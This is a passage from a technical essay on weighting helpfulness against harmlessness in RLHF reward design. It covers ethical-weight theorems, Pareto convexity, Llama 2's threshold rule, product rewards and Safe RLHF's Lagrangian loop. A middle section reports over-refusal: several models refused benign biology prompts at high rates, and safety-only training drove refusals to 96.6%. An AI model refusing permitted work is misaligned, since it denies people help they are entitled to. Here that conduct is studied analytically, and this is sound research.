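The careful answer beats the dangerous one when $w$ is above $1/8.9$, or about 0.11, and beats the refusal when $w$ is below $4/0.1=40$. Most developers would want the careful answer, and any weight between these bounds produces it. But the refusal has the highest harmlessness score, so it is the ethical-optimal response by definition, and the minimal ethical weight is 40. A developer who followed the theorem would choose a weight above 40 and get an assistant that refuses.

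If a binary label, 0 for harmless and −1 for harmful, replaces the graded score, the refusal becomes $(0,0)$, the careful answer $(4,0)$ and the dangerous answer $(5,-1)$. The refusal and the careful answer tie on harmlessness, so the careful answer wins on helpfulness. It also beats the dangerous answer at any weight above 1, with no upper limit. From the same three responses, the theorem now selects the one that developers want.

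Graded scores cause more trouble when one weight has to work for several prompts. Suppose a second prompt has a refusal at $(0,3.0)$, a careful answer at $(2,2.99)$ and a subtly harmful answer at $(5,2.93)$. The careful answer wins only if the weight is between 50 and 200. On the first prompt it wins only between 0.11 and 40, so no single weight produces the careful answer to both prompts, whereas with binary labels any weight above 3 does.

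### Ties leave room for the task

The theorem comes from work on problems in which ethical rewards are sparse and take few values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had in mind objectives that an agent must fulfil completely, such as a robot never stealing an object it is sent to buy. In the Public Civility Game, once the rubbish is in the bin, every harmless route to the destination has the same ethical value, and the agent's own reward makes it take the fastest. Recent work such as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* still uses rewards of this kind.

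Even these rewards can produce near-ties if the environment is random. If a violation reduces the reward by 10, a policy with a 1% chance of committing one loses only 0.1 on average, and a lower chance means a smaller loss. This does not happen with binary labels in one-step RLHF, where each response has a fixed label. As long as every prompt has at least one response labelled harmless, a response labelled harmful scores exactly 1 below the best available, so $M/\delta$ is $M$. A developer who limits helpfulness scores to a range of 10 points can therefore use any weight above 10 for every prompt and response without computing a hull.

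Binary labels also have drawbacks. If the labeller mistakenly marks the dangerous answer as harmless, it ties with the careful answer on harmlessness and wins on helpfulness, whatever the weight. In the graded example, an error of two or three points would not have made the dangerous answer win at a weight of 1. The developer also has to decide where harm begins, and every answer on the harmless side counts as equally harmless. The ties also disappear if the developer trains on a classifier's estimated probability of harm instead of its yes-or-no decision, because a probability is a graded score even when the classifier learned from binary labels.

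Using different rewards for different prompts can also protect careful answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) applies a graded safety reward to harmful prompts and a task reward to harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than a single preference reward for all prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses a similar split and mixes in harmless prompts "to prevent collapse into strict refusals as a safe answer".

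The split in effect gives each kind of prompt its own weight, so one difficult prompt no longer sets the weight for all the others. But on prompts classed as harmful, a careful answer gets no more reward than a refusal. It does get more under OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), because a safe but unhelpful reply gets little reward.

### When helping is also a duty

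The theorem also assumes that an ethical policy exists. This always holds if the ethical reward only penalises harmful content, because a policy that refuses everything is ethical. The ethical-optimal policy is then the most helpful one that never produces harmful content.

Ethics may also require the assistant to help. Suppose a user writes that a friend has swallowed too many tablets and asks how many are dangerous. The dose could help the user judge the emergency, but it could also help somebody plan an overdose. The following scores, also invented, separate prohibitions ($R_N$) from good deeds ($R_E$):

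| Response | $R_N$ | $R_E$ | $R_N+R_E$ | $R_N+2R_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give first-aid advice and an emergency number | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Also state the dangerous dose | −5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The highest $R_N$ is 0 and the highest $R_E$ is 10, and no response has both. This prompt therefore has no ethical response under Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition, and one such prompt means the assistant has no ethical policy. Training on the weighted sum would still produce an answer, but the answer depends on how the designer scales good deeds against violations. The assistant withholds the dose if the two are scaled equally and states it if good deeds count double.

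Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the two rewards separate so that an agent cannot make up for breaking norms by earning praise. Their definition of an ethical policy excludes this trade-off, but maximising the summed reward prevents it only when an ethical policy exists.

A single harmlessness score meets the condition automatically, but duties may still conflict, with one counted under harmlessness and the other under helpfulness. Under the BeaverTails rules for safety labels, a refusal to help in an emergency would probably count as safe, since it contains nothing risky. The duty to help would then count only towards helpfulness, which under the theorem only decides between equally harmless responses. A developer who regards failing to help as a harm has to include that failure in the harmlessness score, because otherwise no weight can protect the duty to help.

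### How often current models over-refuse

Current models still refuse some harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal, at widely varying rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 frontier models in May 2026 on 141 biology prompts. The prompts were grouped into 47 sets of three. Each set posed similar protein-design tasks about a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target (one with both legitimate and dangerous uses). The prompts in one set asked for a molecule that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three other language models classified the replies.

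Depending on the model, 0.1% to 94.6% of replies were outright refusals. A third of the prompts were benign, so the model with the highest rate must have refused at least about 84% of them. Frequent refusal didn't imply good judgement, since Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

We cannot tell from these figures whether a large harmlessness weight caused the refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that the provider was a strong predictor of refusal, with Anthropic's models refusing most, and that 99.8% of Anthropic's outright refusals carried the same policy code. They attribute the effect more to the system through which users reach the models than to the models' parameters. A filter outside the model can block a request whatever harmlessness weight the developer used in training.

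*GlobeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well language models simulate text-based environments, shows similar behaviour. Four of the 20 models tested, all versions of Claude, accounted for every provider refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the benchmark's items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%. Separate safety classifiers made the blocks on cybersecurity grounds. *GlobeBench* was not designed to measure over-refusal, so some of these refusals may have been justified.

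Over-refusal has become a much smaller problem on general-purpose tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six production models on several thousand harmless prompts, most of which look unsafe, and described the classic test sets as close to saturated. Over-refusal may now occur mainly in specialised fields such as biology and security.

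Differences between models are also hard to explain by weights alone. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, most of them older. Their refusal rates on borderline but benign prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and these rates barely correlated with rates of compliance with harmful requests ($r=-0.03$). If the models differed only in their harmlessness weight, the ones that refused more should have complied less. But Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer benign prompts than Llama-3-8B (0.80% against 11.12%) and also complied with fewer harmful requests (0.16% against 0.30%). Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that later training shapes these differences, but they did not vary the training.

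The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one experiment that did change the reward. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B received a reward of 1 if a classifier judged its output safe and 0 otherwise. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers the whole test set, the trained model must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

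This reward was binary, so a careful answer and a refusal received the same score. Because helpfulness had zero weight, both responses were optimal, and training produced a model that refused. If harmlessness had instead had a very large weight and helpfulness any positive weight, the careful answer would have scored higher.

The Qwen team also tried a hybrid reward, which added a helpfulness score and capped the reward at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated 98.1% of responses as safe. Since nine in ten test prompts were harmful, the model must usually have responded to harmful requests safely without refusing, like the careful answer in the example. A second judge, the larger language model Qwen3-235B, rated only 86.5% of these responses as safe, compared with 99.7% under the safety-only reward. The experiment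 cannot separate the effect of the helpfulness score from that of the explicit penalty on refusals.

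## Convexity and non-linear combinations of rewards

The Qwen team's hybrid reward had caps, so it was not a plain weighted sum. Researchers who move away from weighted sums often argue that fixed weights cannot reach the parts of a Pareto front that bend inwards. Whether this applies to language models depends on which set of policies one considers.

### Which set is convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The value vectors of all randomised policies form such a set. To see why, take two policies with value vectors $\mathbf{V}^1$ and $\mathbf{V}^2$. Before each episode, toss a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$, and follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails. The average result is

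$$\lambda\,\mathbf{V}^1+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{V}^2,$$

and as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, this covers every point on the line between the two.

In a finite MDP, an agent can match the expected returns of a coin flip between two policies without remembering how the coin landed. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the value vectors of policies that look only at the current state form a closed convex polytope, and that deterministic policies reach all its corners. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, mixing two policies means averaging the probabilities they give to each response.

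When the set of attainable values is convex, weights can reach the whole Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves this for randomised policies, and also that strictly positive weights never lead to a dominated policy. *Panacea* (2024) makes a similar argument for language models, assuming the set is convex. However, all the policies on a flat edge of the polytope tie at the same weight, so training at that weight could end anywhere on the edge. A KL penalty removes these ties by curving the front.

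### Where convexity fails

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With weights $v$ and $1-v$, they score $10v$, 4 and $10(1-v)$. Either $v$ or $1-v$ is at least one half, so the first or third response always scores at least 5, and the second never scores highest. Choosing between the first and third by a fair coin toss gives average rewards of (5, 5), which are higher than (4, 4) in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

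A deterministic policy cannot toss the coin, so its only possible values on this prompt are three separate points, which do not form a convex set. This matters less when there are many prompts. With 100 equally common prompts of this kind, a deterministic policy can answer 50 in full and decline the other 50, which also averages (5, 5).

A network of fixed size can also fail because it may be able to represent two policies but not a mixture of them. For example, a crude model might write an answer in two halves, making each half open with probability $p$ and guarded otherwise, without access to the first half when it writes the second. Two open halves make the (10, 0) response, two guarded halves make the (0, 10) response, and one of each makes the (4, 4) response. This model can produce either extreme every time, but at $p=0.5$ it produces the moderate response half the time and averages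 only (4.5, 4.5).

Raising $p$ always increases helpfulness and lowers harmlessness, so every value of $p$ is Pareto-optimal among the policies this model can represent. Yet for any fixed weights, the combined score is highest at $p=0$ or $p=1$, so maximizing it never selects a value in between. Real language models condition on earlier tokens, so they avoid this failure, but they could have subtler ones. A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping two trained models and choosing one at random for each conversation.

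None of this undermines the weight theorem, whose proof never uses convexity, but it matters to a developer who wants a compromise.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights are a serious limitation for language models. They point out that weighted sums miss non-convex parts of a Pareto front, and that the mapping from a model's parameters to its scores is highly non-linear and non-convex. They conclude that no single fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs.

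But a non-convex mapping can produce a convex set of values. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the (10, 0) response with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and the (0, 10) response otherwise. Each score is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, which is neither convex nor concave. Yet the attainable values, $(10p,\,10-10p)$, form a straight line segment, which is convex. A non-convex mapping can make training difficult, because an algorithm that improves the parameters in small steps may get stuck or move slowly, but it does not imply that the front has parts that no weight can reach.

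One of the two methods Lu and colleagues propose keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor that grows when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. The factor is the same for every objective, so it never changes their relative weights. GRPO's normalisation should also cancel it almost entirely.

The other method does change the relative weights. It estimates the gradient of each objective, meaning the direction in which the parameters should move to improve it. If $J_i$ is the expected reward on objective $i$, the method computes

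$$I_i=\Big\langle \nabla J_i,\;\sum_k \nabla J_k\Big\rangle$$

and multiplies the objective's weight by an exponential of $I_i$ before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. An objective gains weight if it still has a large gradient of its own or if improving it also helps the others.

In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct, short and clearly structured answers. The gradient-based method started from equal weights, but the weight on short answers soon fell to about 0.2 while the weight on correctness kept growing. The table averages the GRPO results over the model versions on each run's front and lists the weights in the order correctness, brevity, clarity.

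| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed weights 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based weights | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed weights 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, other training settings | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The last row comes from the experiments on the first method, which used a constant learning rate and standard limits on the size of each update. With those settings, fixed weights did about as well as the gradient-based method. With another algorithm, RLOO, the same fixed weights and settings gave slightly higher accuracy than the gradient-based method (0.830 against 0.820) and shorter answers (565 tokens against 701), but slightly lower clarity.

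The reported advantage is also better evidence about training than about the shape of the front. Lu and colleagues say that their gradient-based fronts dominate the fixed-weight ones under two algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE. A policy that dominates another has a higher weighted sum for every set of positive weights, so a fixed-weight run that had reached its optimum could not be dominated. If the test scores track the training rewards, the fixed-weight runs must therefore have stopped short of their optimum. To show that the front itself is non-convex, the experiments would have to find a policy on the front that could not be reached with any fixed weighting, even with perfect training. They used only three fixed weightings, all fairly close to equal, which is too few to show this.

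Changing the weights may still be a good way to train. The objectives levelled off at different times, and a developer can save effort by moving weight away from one the model has already learned. But the gains were limited for two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell when their answers got shorter. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in the same way, but Lu and colleagues did not test that pair.

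### The average of the utilities

The coin toss beats the moderate answer if we compare only their average scores, as we have so far. But if a harmlessness score of 0 means that someone gets hurt, the coin toss hurts someone in half of all conversations, while the moderate answer never does. The extra caution in the other half doesn't help the people who get hurt.

One reply is that if the scores measured harm correctly, a higher average would mean less total harm, so the coin toss would be better. That holds only if safety for one person can offset harm to another, and if going from 0 to 4 matters no more per point than going from 4 to 10. Someone who rejects either assumption needs to judge each conversation before averaging.

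Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of total rewards in one episode, and let $u$ be a utility function that turns such a list into a single number. There are two ways to judge a policy:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

The expression on the left is the utility of the average result, and the one on the right is the average utility of each episode. They are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, the generalised Gini function sorts the scores and gives more weight to the lower ones. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the three options compare as follows:

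| Policy | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Either extreme every time | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Moderate answer every time | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | 5 | 3.33 |

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this function to show that a search for fair policies should include randomised ones. This is right if the objective is the utility of the average, which is highest for the coin toss, but randomising does not help if the objective is the average utility, which is highest for the moderate answer.

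Vamplew and colleagues stress that a non-linear utility should be applied to the total reward over an episode, not to the reward at each step. When an episode is a single response, the total and the per-step reward are the same, so $u$ defines a new reward for each response. A developer could replace the harmlessness score with its square root, so that improvements near zero count for more. The three responses would then be worth (10, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 3.16), and the moderate one would score highest at any harmlessness weight between 3 and about 3.44. A weight can therefore select the moderate answer once the score reflects how bad each outcome is. Above 3.44, the most harmless response scores highest, as the weight theorem implies.

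### Ethical agents judged by the episode

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (August 2026), Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley tested what difference this makes in Craftax, a survival game. In their main task, the agent must not kill harmless creatures, although they are easy food. Three of the four methods they compared use penalties that add up: a fixed penalty for each killing (some versions also ended the episode after too many killings), a sweep over five weights, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts the penalty until the average number of killings meets a limit.

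The fourth method maximises the average utility of each episode. If $v$ is the number of violations and $R$ is the game score, its utility with a budget of one violation is

$$u=\sigma\big(12\,(1.5-v)\big)\,R-v.$$

The first factor is close to 1 for up to one violation and close to 0 for two or more. An episode with a game score of 34 therefore has a utility of about 32.9 with one violation and −1.9 with two. To train the agent on this utility, Singh and colleagues reward it at each step with the change in $u$, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. They also let the agent see its running totals, because the best action depends on how much of the budget it has used.

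All four methods reached the same frontier of average score against average violations. An agent trained without any ethical penalty scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Bringing killings close to zero cost every method about 16% of that score. The differences appeared in individual episodes:

| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
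|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison with the Lagrangian method is fairer, because both agents had nearly the same average score and violation rate. The fixed-weight agent scored about a point higher and committed almost twice as many violations per step, so its longer tail is partly due to a different trade-off between score and violations. To check whether the running totals caused the improvement, Singh and colleagues also gave them to an agent trained on a weighted sum. Its worst episodes were about as bad as those of ordinary weighted-sum agents with similar scores.

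A plot of averages cannot show such differences. Suppose one agent commits one violation in every episode, while another commits none in half its episodes and two in the rest. If both always score 34, they sit at the same point on the plot, but their average utilities are 32.9 and 16. The attainable averages also form a convex set, so the weighted-sum methods can trace its frontier, and the per-episode method can at best match them there. Singh and colleagues note that if a method seemed to beat the linear baselines on such a plot, this would suggest that the baselines were badly tuned. The same caution applies to the results on dynamic weights.

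The study covers one game, with three training runs per setting. The gap was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode method averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian method averaged 3.73. But the agents made little use of their budget in this task, and Singh and colleagues call it a weaker test.

For a chatbot that gives a single response with a yes-or-no safety label, the distinction disappears, because the violation rate determines the whole distribution. It matters for long conversations and for agents that take many actions, where two systems with the same average can differ in how often they fail badly.

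### Llama 2's safety threshold

Language-model developers have used non-linear rules for years. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta combined a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, for its chat models:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. It then converted $R_c$ to log-odds, standardised the results and subtracted a KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

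On ordinary prompts, the rule has the same advantage over a weighted sum that binary labels have, because small differences in safety no longer matter once a response passes the threshold. But only safety counts on tagged prompts, so over-refusal returns there.

However, an optimal policy under this rule is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal. Suppose an untagged prompt has one response with a helpfulness of 0.05 and a safety of 0.14, and another with 0.06 and 0.16. The second is better on both counts. The first response's safety score is below the threshold, so its reward is that score, 0.14, while the second's reward is its helpfulness score, 0.06. Training would therefore favour the worse response, which no weighted sum with positive weights would do.

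The threshold also requires a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone do not provide. Meta checked its reward models against human ratings and found them well calibrated overall. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If the same rate held on untagged prompts, the rule would score the other 45% of unsafe responses only on helpfulness.

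### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a smoother rule when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt is

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where the helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ both run from 0 to 1. A serious violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Minor violations get intermediate scores. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative.

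This reward selects the moderate answer in the three-response example. If 10 points correspond to a score of 1, both extremes get 0 and the moderate answer gets $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. The coin toss also gets 0, because each response's scores are multiplied before any averaging.

But safety does not always come first. A response with $h=1$ and $s=0.5$ earns 0.5, while a fully safe one with $h=0.4$ earns only 0.4. The weight theorem would let a developer fix this by raising the weight on safety, whereas the product has no weight to raise. One could add one as an exponent, although OpenAI's method does not. Since

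$$\log(h\,s^w)=\log h+w\log s,$$

ranking responses by $h\,s^w$ is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of logarithms, and the ratio argument applies again. In this example, the safe response wins if

$$w>\frac{\log(1/0.4)}{\log(1/0.5)}\approx1.32.$$

This works only if the safe response has some helpfulness, because a response with $h=0$ scores zero whatever the exponent. Giving credit for indirect help therefore matters on prompts where the only safe reply is a refusal. If the exponent were very large, a slightly safer refusal would again beat a careful answer.

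Multiplying scores instead of adding them also changes which scoring errors are harmless. Doubling every safety score changes the trade-off in a weighted sum but doesn't affect the ranking by product. Subtracting a constant from every safety score doesn't affect the ranking by weighted sum, but it can change the ranking by product. If a stricter grader lowered both safety scores in the example by 0.2, the products would become 0.3 and 0.32, and the safe response would win.

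A KL penalty would create a further problem, because the product cannot make the reward gap between a safe and an unsafe response larger than the safe response's own reward. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the reference model is equally likely to give a fully safe response or one with $s=0$. If the safe response has a helpfulness of 0.9, the optimal policy gives the unsafe one about 0.01% of the time. If the safe response is a refusal with a helpfulness of 0.3, the rate is 4.7%. The product therefore discourages unsafe responses least on prompts where little safe help is possible, which are often the most dangerous. With a weighted sum, a developer could compensate by raising the weight on safety.

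OpenAI compared this approach with its earlier refusal training, using two models whose training was otherwise the same. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the older approach. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On prompts with harmful intent, an automated grader scored the new model's safe responses more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, though safety fell slightly on the prompts about illegal activity. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from multiplying the two scores, because the new approach also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not report a test against a weighted sum of the same scores.

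## Lagrange multipliers and fixed penalties in safe RLHF

A developer who doesn't know how much weight to give harmlessness may still know how much harm is acceptable. Constrained methods start from that limit and learn the weight during training. How closely the learned weight resembles an ethical weight depends on how strict the limit is and whether it applies to each response or only to the average across responses.

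### Safe RLHF's loop

Dai and colleagues began with a strict goal, which was to find the most helpful model that never gives a response with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot check every possible response, so they settled for a limit $b$ on the average cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le b.$$

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on each unit of excess cost:

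$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-b\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is the familiar weighted sum, with $R_{\text{eth}}=-C$ and $w=\lambda$. The Lagrange multiplier is therefore a harmlessness weight that changes during training. At each step, training makes responses with a high $R-\lambda C$ more likely. The multiplier then moves according to a moving average $\bar C_k$ of recent costs:

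$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar C_k-b\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.04$ and $\lambda=1$, the multiplier rises by 22% when the average cost is 5 points above the limit and falls by 18% when it is 5 points below. Updating the logarithm of the multiplier keeps the multiplier positive.

Dai and colleagues also divide the combined score by $1+\lambda$ and charge half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. Together, these choices give the objective

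$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}].$$

As with any weights that add up to 1, the KL penalty then becomes relatively stronger as the multiplier rises, and even an infinite multiplier leaves some unsafe responses. In the earlier example of a safe response and an unsafe one that is 2 points more helpful and 1 point less harmless, the lowest possible unsafe rate at their setting of $\beta=0.1$ is about one in 500 million, which is too low to matter much in practice.

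### The Beaver models

The 2023 experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small model even then. On the evaluation prompts, 53.08% of its responses were harmful. Dai and colleagues put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected new responses and human judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the loop. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

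Beaver-v3 gave harmful responses 2.45% of the time. In human comparisons, its Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses, were 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The improvement comes from the whole procedure, including the new prompts and annotations, so it does not measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

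Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF against fixed weights. They trained models on $R-\nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with Alpaca-7B's. The low and high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed weight could have matched Safe RLHF. If the multiplier settles at some $\lambda^*$, the final policy is also optimal for a fixed weight of $\lambda^*$ with the same KL penalty. The best weight may have fallen between the values tested, or training may have stopped short of the optimum. The KL penalty could also have differed. If the fixed-weight runs kept $\beta=0.1$ without dividing by $1+\nu$, the penalty at $\nu=100$ was about 50 times weaker than the one Safe RLHF would apply at the same multiplier, which would make over-optimisation more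 likely.

### The ethical weight as a multiplier

An ethical-optimal policy also solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_0^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{eth}}^{\pi}\ge V_{\text{eth}}^{*}.$$

In terms of cost, this is the strictest limit that any policy can meet. (Both values here are averages over starting states, each of which must have positive probability.)

In a finite MDP without a KL penalty, this problem is a linear program. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and both values are linear in these frequencies. A linear program with an optimal solution always has a finite multiplier, however narrowly a policy can satisfy the constraint.

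The multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable task value rises as the limit loosens. In the two-response example, allowing an unsafe rate of $t$ raises helpfulness by up to $2t$ points, so the multiplier is 2. In the Public Civility Game, where loosening the limit moves the agent towards the regimented policy, the multiplier is 0.7. Both values match the minimal ethical weights found earlier. In general, when the minimal ethical weight is positive, it equals the smallest multiplier for the strictest limit.

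As before, the weight has to be slightly larger than this to break the tie with a rival.

### What the KL penalty changes

Suppose the two-response example also has a KL penalty, with a reference model that gives each response half the time. The safe response has cost 0 and the unsafe one has cost 1, so the average cost is the unsafe rate $p$. The strictest limit requires $p=0$. As before, the rate at which increasing $p$ reduces the KL penalty grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite multiplier can enforce this limit.

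Slater's condition is the usual way to guarantee a finite multiplier for problems with a concave objective, such as this one. It requires some policy to meet the limit with slack, which no policy can do at the strictest limit. The linear program did not need this condition, but the KL penalty makes the problem non-linear.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, rely on duality in this setting. Their method finds the best policy for a given multiplier with DPO, using comparisons relabelled according to $R-\lambda C$, and then adjusts the multiplier by the excess cost. They argue that because the objective is concave in the policy, the minimum of the dual function equals the best constrained result. In the example, the dual function at the strictest limit is

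$$g(\lambda)=\beta\log\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,e^{(2-\lambda)/\beta}\Big).$$

It falls towards the correct value, $-0.69\beta$, but has no minimum, so the multiplier would keep rising. If the multiplier rises at a rate equal to the excess cost and the policy is always optimal for the current multiplier, the unsafe rate after a long time $t$ is about $\beta/t$, so each tenfold cut in the rate would multiply the time needed by ten.

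Looser limits solve this. If the developer allows an unsafe rate of $\varepsilon$, the multiplier is

$$\lambda^*=2+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is the weight $w_\varepsilon$ derived earlier for a tolerated rate. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 2.46 for a rate of 1%.

A more general bound needs only one policy $\tilde\pi$ whose average cost is below the limit by some amount $s>0$. Let $J$ be helpfulness minus the KL penalty, and $J^*$ the best value of $J$ within the limit. At the price $\lambda^*$ no policy can score more than $J^*$, so $J(\tilde\pi)+\lambda^*s\le J^*$ and

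$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\tilde\pi)}{s}.$$

In the example, with $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\beta=0.1$, always giving the safe response leaves slack of 0.01. The bound is then 2.56, close to the true value of 2.46.

Safe RLHF normally has such slack, because its cost model scores many responses far below the limit. But when the limit applies to an average, slack means that low costs on some prompts can offset harm on others. This can't happen at the strictest limit, because every prompt must already have its lowest possible cost.

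### What an average permits

Suppose a model gives a response with a cost of −1 to each of 99 prompts and one with a cost of 50 to another prompt. The average is

$$\frac{99\times(-1)+50}{100}=-0.49,$$

which passes a limit of 0. If these are also the most helpful responses, the limit has no effect on the optimum and the correct multiplier is 0. Safe RLHF would lower the multiplier towards zero and train on helpfulness alone.

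A small fixed weight would have prevented the harmful response. If the alternative on that prompt has a cost of −1 and is 2 points less helpful, it scores higher than the harmful response at any weight above $2/51$, or about 0.04. The comparison in the ethical-weight theorem is between responses to the same prompt, so the low costs on the other 99 prompts would not have affected the choice.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". The results for Constrained DPO, the method from Liu, Zheng and Sun, show how large it can be. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts from several models, all based on Llama-2-7B except Beaver-v1:

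| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues consider the last model the best because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the cost limit of 0. But if its costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 16.70, about 49% of its responses would have costs above zero. The same rough calculation gives 13% for Beaver-v1. Peng and colleagues found that 9% of Beaver-v1's responses had positive costs on a different test set, so the approximation seems reasonable.

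Peng and colleagues also tested whether Safe RLHF would correct the problem. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made the model little safer. In one comparison, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

### Penalising each unsafe response

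Their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization, sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}].$$

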